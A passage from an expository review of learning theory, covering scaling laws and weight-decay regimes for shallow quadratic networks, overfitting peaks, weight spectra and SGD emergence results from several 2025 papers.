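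The third row comes from Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, who studied the minimum of the training loss with weight decay for students with at least d neurons. Limited data again act like a noise matrix added to the target. When label noise of variance δ dominates, this matrix has strength δd²/(4n). With the target's eigenvalues scaled to √d·j^(−γ), the student can see those above the square root of this strength, which gives

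K = (4n/(δd))^(1/(2γ)).

With γ = 1, δ = 0.5, d = 200 and n = 40,000, K is 40. The resulting error has the same exponent as the lowest possible error that Nguyen and Barbier found for odd activations, although their argument involves individual neurons rather than only eigenvalues. Defilippis, Xu and colleagues show that well-tuned weight decay achieves the best possible rate here too.

### Overfitting and the shape of the learning curve

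Getting that rate depends on the penalty. The student's matrix also contains eigenvalues that come only from the noise, and the best penalty is just large enough to remove them, because a larger one would shrink the useful eigenvalues more. If the penalty is too small, the error follows the third row of the table at first and then rises, because the network fits noise. For γ = 1, the error starts to rise when n/d reaches about d^(4/9) and peaks when n is of order d². At d = 800, ignoring constants, more data makes the network worse between roughly 16,000 and 640,000 samples. After the peak, the error falls like d²/n.

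A strong penalty changes the slope of the learning curve. If its weight relative to the summed squared errors stays fixed as n grows, the error falls first like n^(−(2−1/γ)) and later like n⁻². For γ = 1, the same target can produce learning curves with exponents of 1/2, 1 or 2, depending on the penalty and the range of n. One can't infer γ from a measured exponent without knowing which regime the network is in.

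The eigenvalues of the trained weights help distinguish the regimes. Defilippis, Xu and colleagues split the test error into three parts: target directions the student has not learned, errors in the directions it has learned, and fitted noise. In the spectrum, the learned directions appear as isolated large eigenvalues and the fitted noise as a continuous mass near zero. Once n is very large, almost all of the target's eigenvalues emerge and the spectrum develops a heavy tail. Earlier empirical work had associated heavy-tailed weight spectra with good generalisation, and in this model the association can be derived from the equations.

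These results rest on a conjecture. The equations for the minimum of the loss are proved only for fixed n/d² and a fixed penalty. Defilippis, Xu and colleagues insert the actual n, d and eigenvalues, as one does with a deterministic equivalent, and conjecture that the relative error vanishes whenever n and d are large. They chose this approach because physicists had used the ridge regression formulas in the same way for years before anyone proved that it works. In their simulations, with d from 100 to 800 and three penalty strengths, the formulas matched the errors across the whole range of n, including the constants. If the conjecture is true, one formula gives the error of a quadratic network with known n and d, and there is no need to choose a sample scaling.

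### Slow decay and other activations

If γ is below 1/2, no small group of directions carries most of the variance. Ben Arous and colleagues show that the student then needs a width proportional to the target's number of directions, r. The error no longer follows a power law in time. It starts at 1 and, if the student is wide enough, reaches zero at a finite time, measured in units of r·log d. When all strengths are equal (γ = 0), it drops in one step. Their theorem requires about d·r^(1+γ) samples, and they conjecture that d·r is enough. These sample counts agree for equal strengths, and as r approaches d they give the d² samples of the proportional limit.

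In *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) proved a similar law for even activations whose lowest Hermite component has degree k > 2. The target has P perpendicular neurons, the p-th with strength p^(−γ), and SGD trains both layers at once. With learning rate η, the student learns neuron p abruptly, at a time of about p^γ·d^(k/2−1)/η. As in the quadratic case, the sudden drops in the loss add up to a smooth power law in time, with the same exponent.

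Once one student neuron has matched a target neuron, the remaining error no longer contains that part of the target, so the other student neurons aren't drawn to it. Training therefore needs no separate procedure to keep all the student neurons from converging to the strongest target neuron, and a student with on the order of P log P neurons can learn the whole target. This takes about d^(k−1) samples times a power of P, with the same power of d that SGD needs for a single neuron.

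Neither theorem comes close to applying to networks of ordinary size. For γ < 1/2, the result of Ben Arous and colleagues covers only a fraction 1 − (log d)^(−1/8) of the student's N possible directions. That fraction is 23% at d = 3,200 and would reach 90% only at d = e^(10⁸). Ren and colleagues require d to exceed a quantity that is at least 10²⁴ for ten target neurons, before counting several further factors. These sufficient conditions probably reflect the proof techniques more than the networks' actual behavior. Both theorems also restrict the target's width to a small power of d, so they don't cover N proportional to d.

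### Depth, other architectures and ordinary training

For deeper targets, the replica method gives the lowest possible error for some activations, but training is less well understood. Zhou and colleagues kept the second layer fixed and left trainable second layers and deeper networks to later work. Martin and colleagues derived equations for training both layers of a quadratic network together, but did not analyse how the solutions behave.

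Similar exact results exist for some other architectures. Martin and colleagues list analyses of bilinear regression and attention networks, which belong to the same family of scalings. Defilippis, Xu and colleagues treat a diagonal linear network, in which each neuron sees one input coordinate. Weight decay on its two layers is equivalent to the LASSO, a classical method that here penalises the sum of the absolute values of the products of their weights. Replacing n/d with n in the quadratic network's error rates gives those of the diagonal network, except close to the interpolation threshold. There, the error due to overfitting grows like (n/d²)^(2/5) for the quadratic network and like 1/log(d/n) for the diagonal one.

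Ordinary training differs from the theory in several ways. The dynamical equations of Martin and colleagues allow any loss function and any label noise, and they extend from gradient flow to gradient descent with finite steps. But their predictions for the end of training cover only squared error with Gaussian noise. The one-pass SGD of Zhou and colleagues is a poor model of image classification, where training goes through the same images many times. They consider it close to how large language models are trained, since that training uses most of the text only once or twice.
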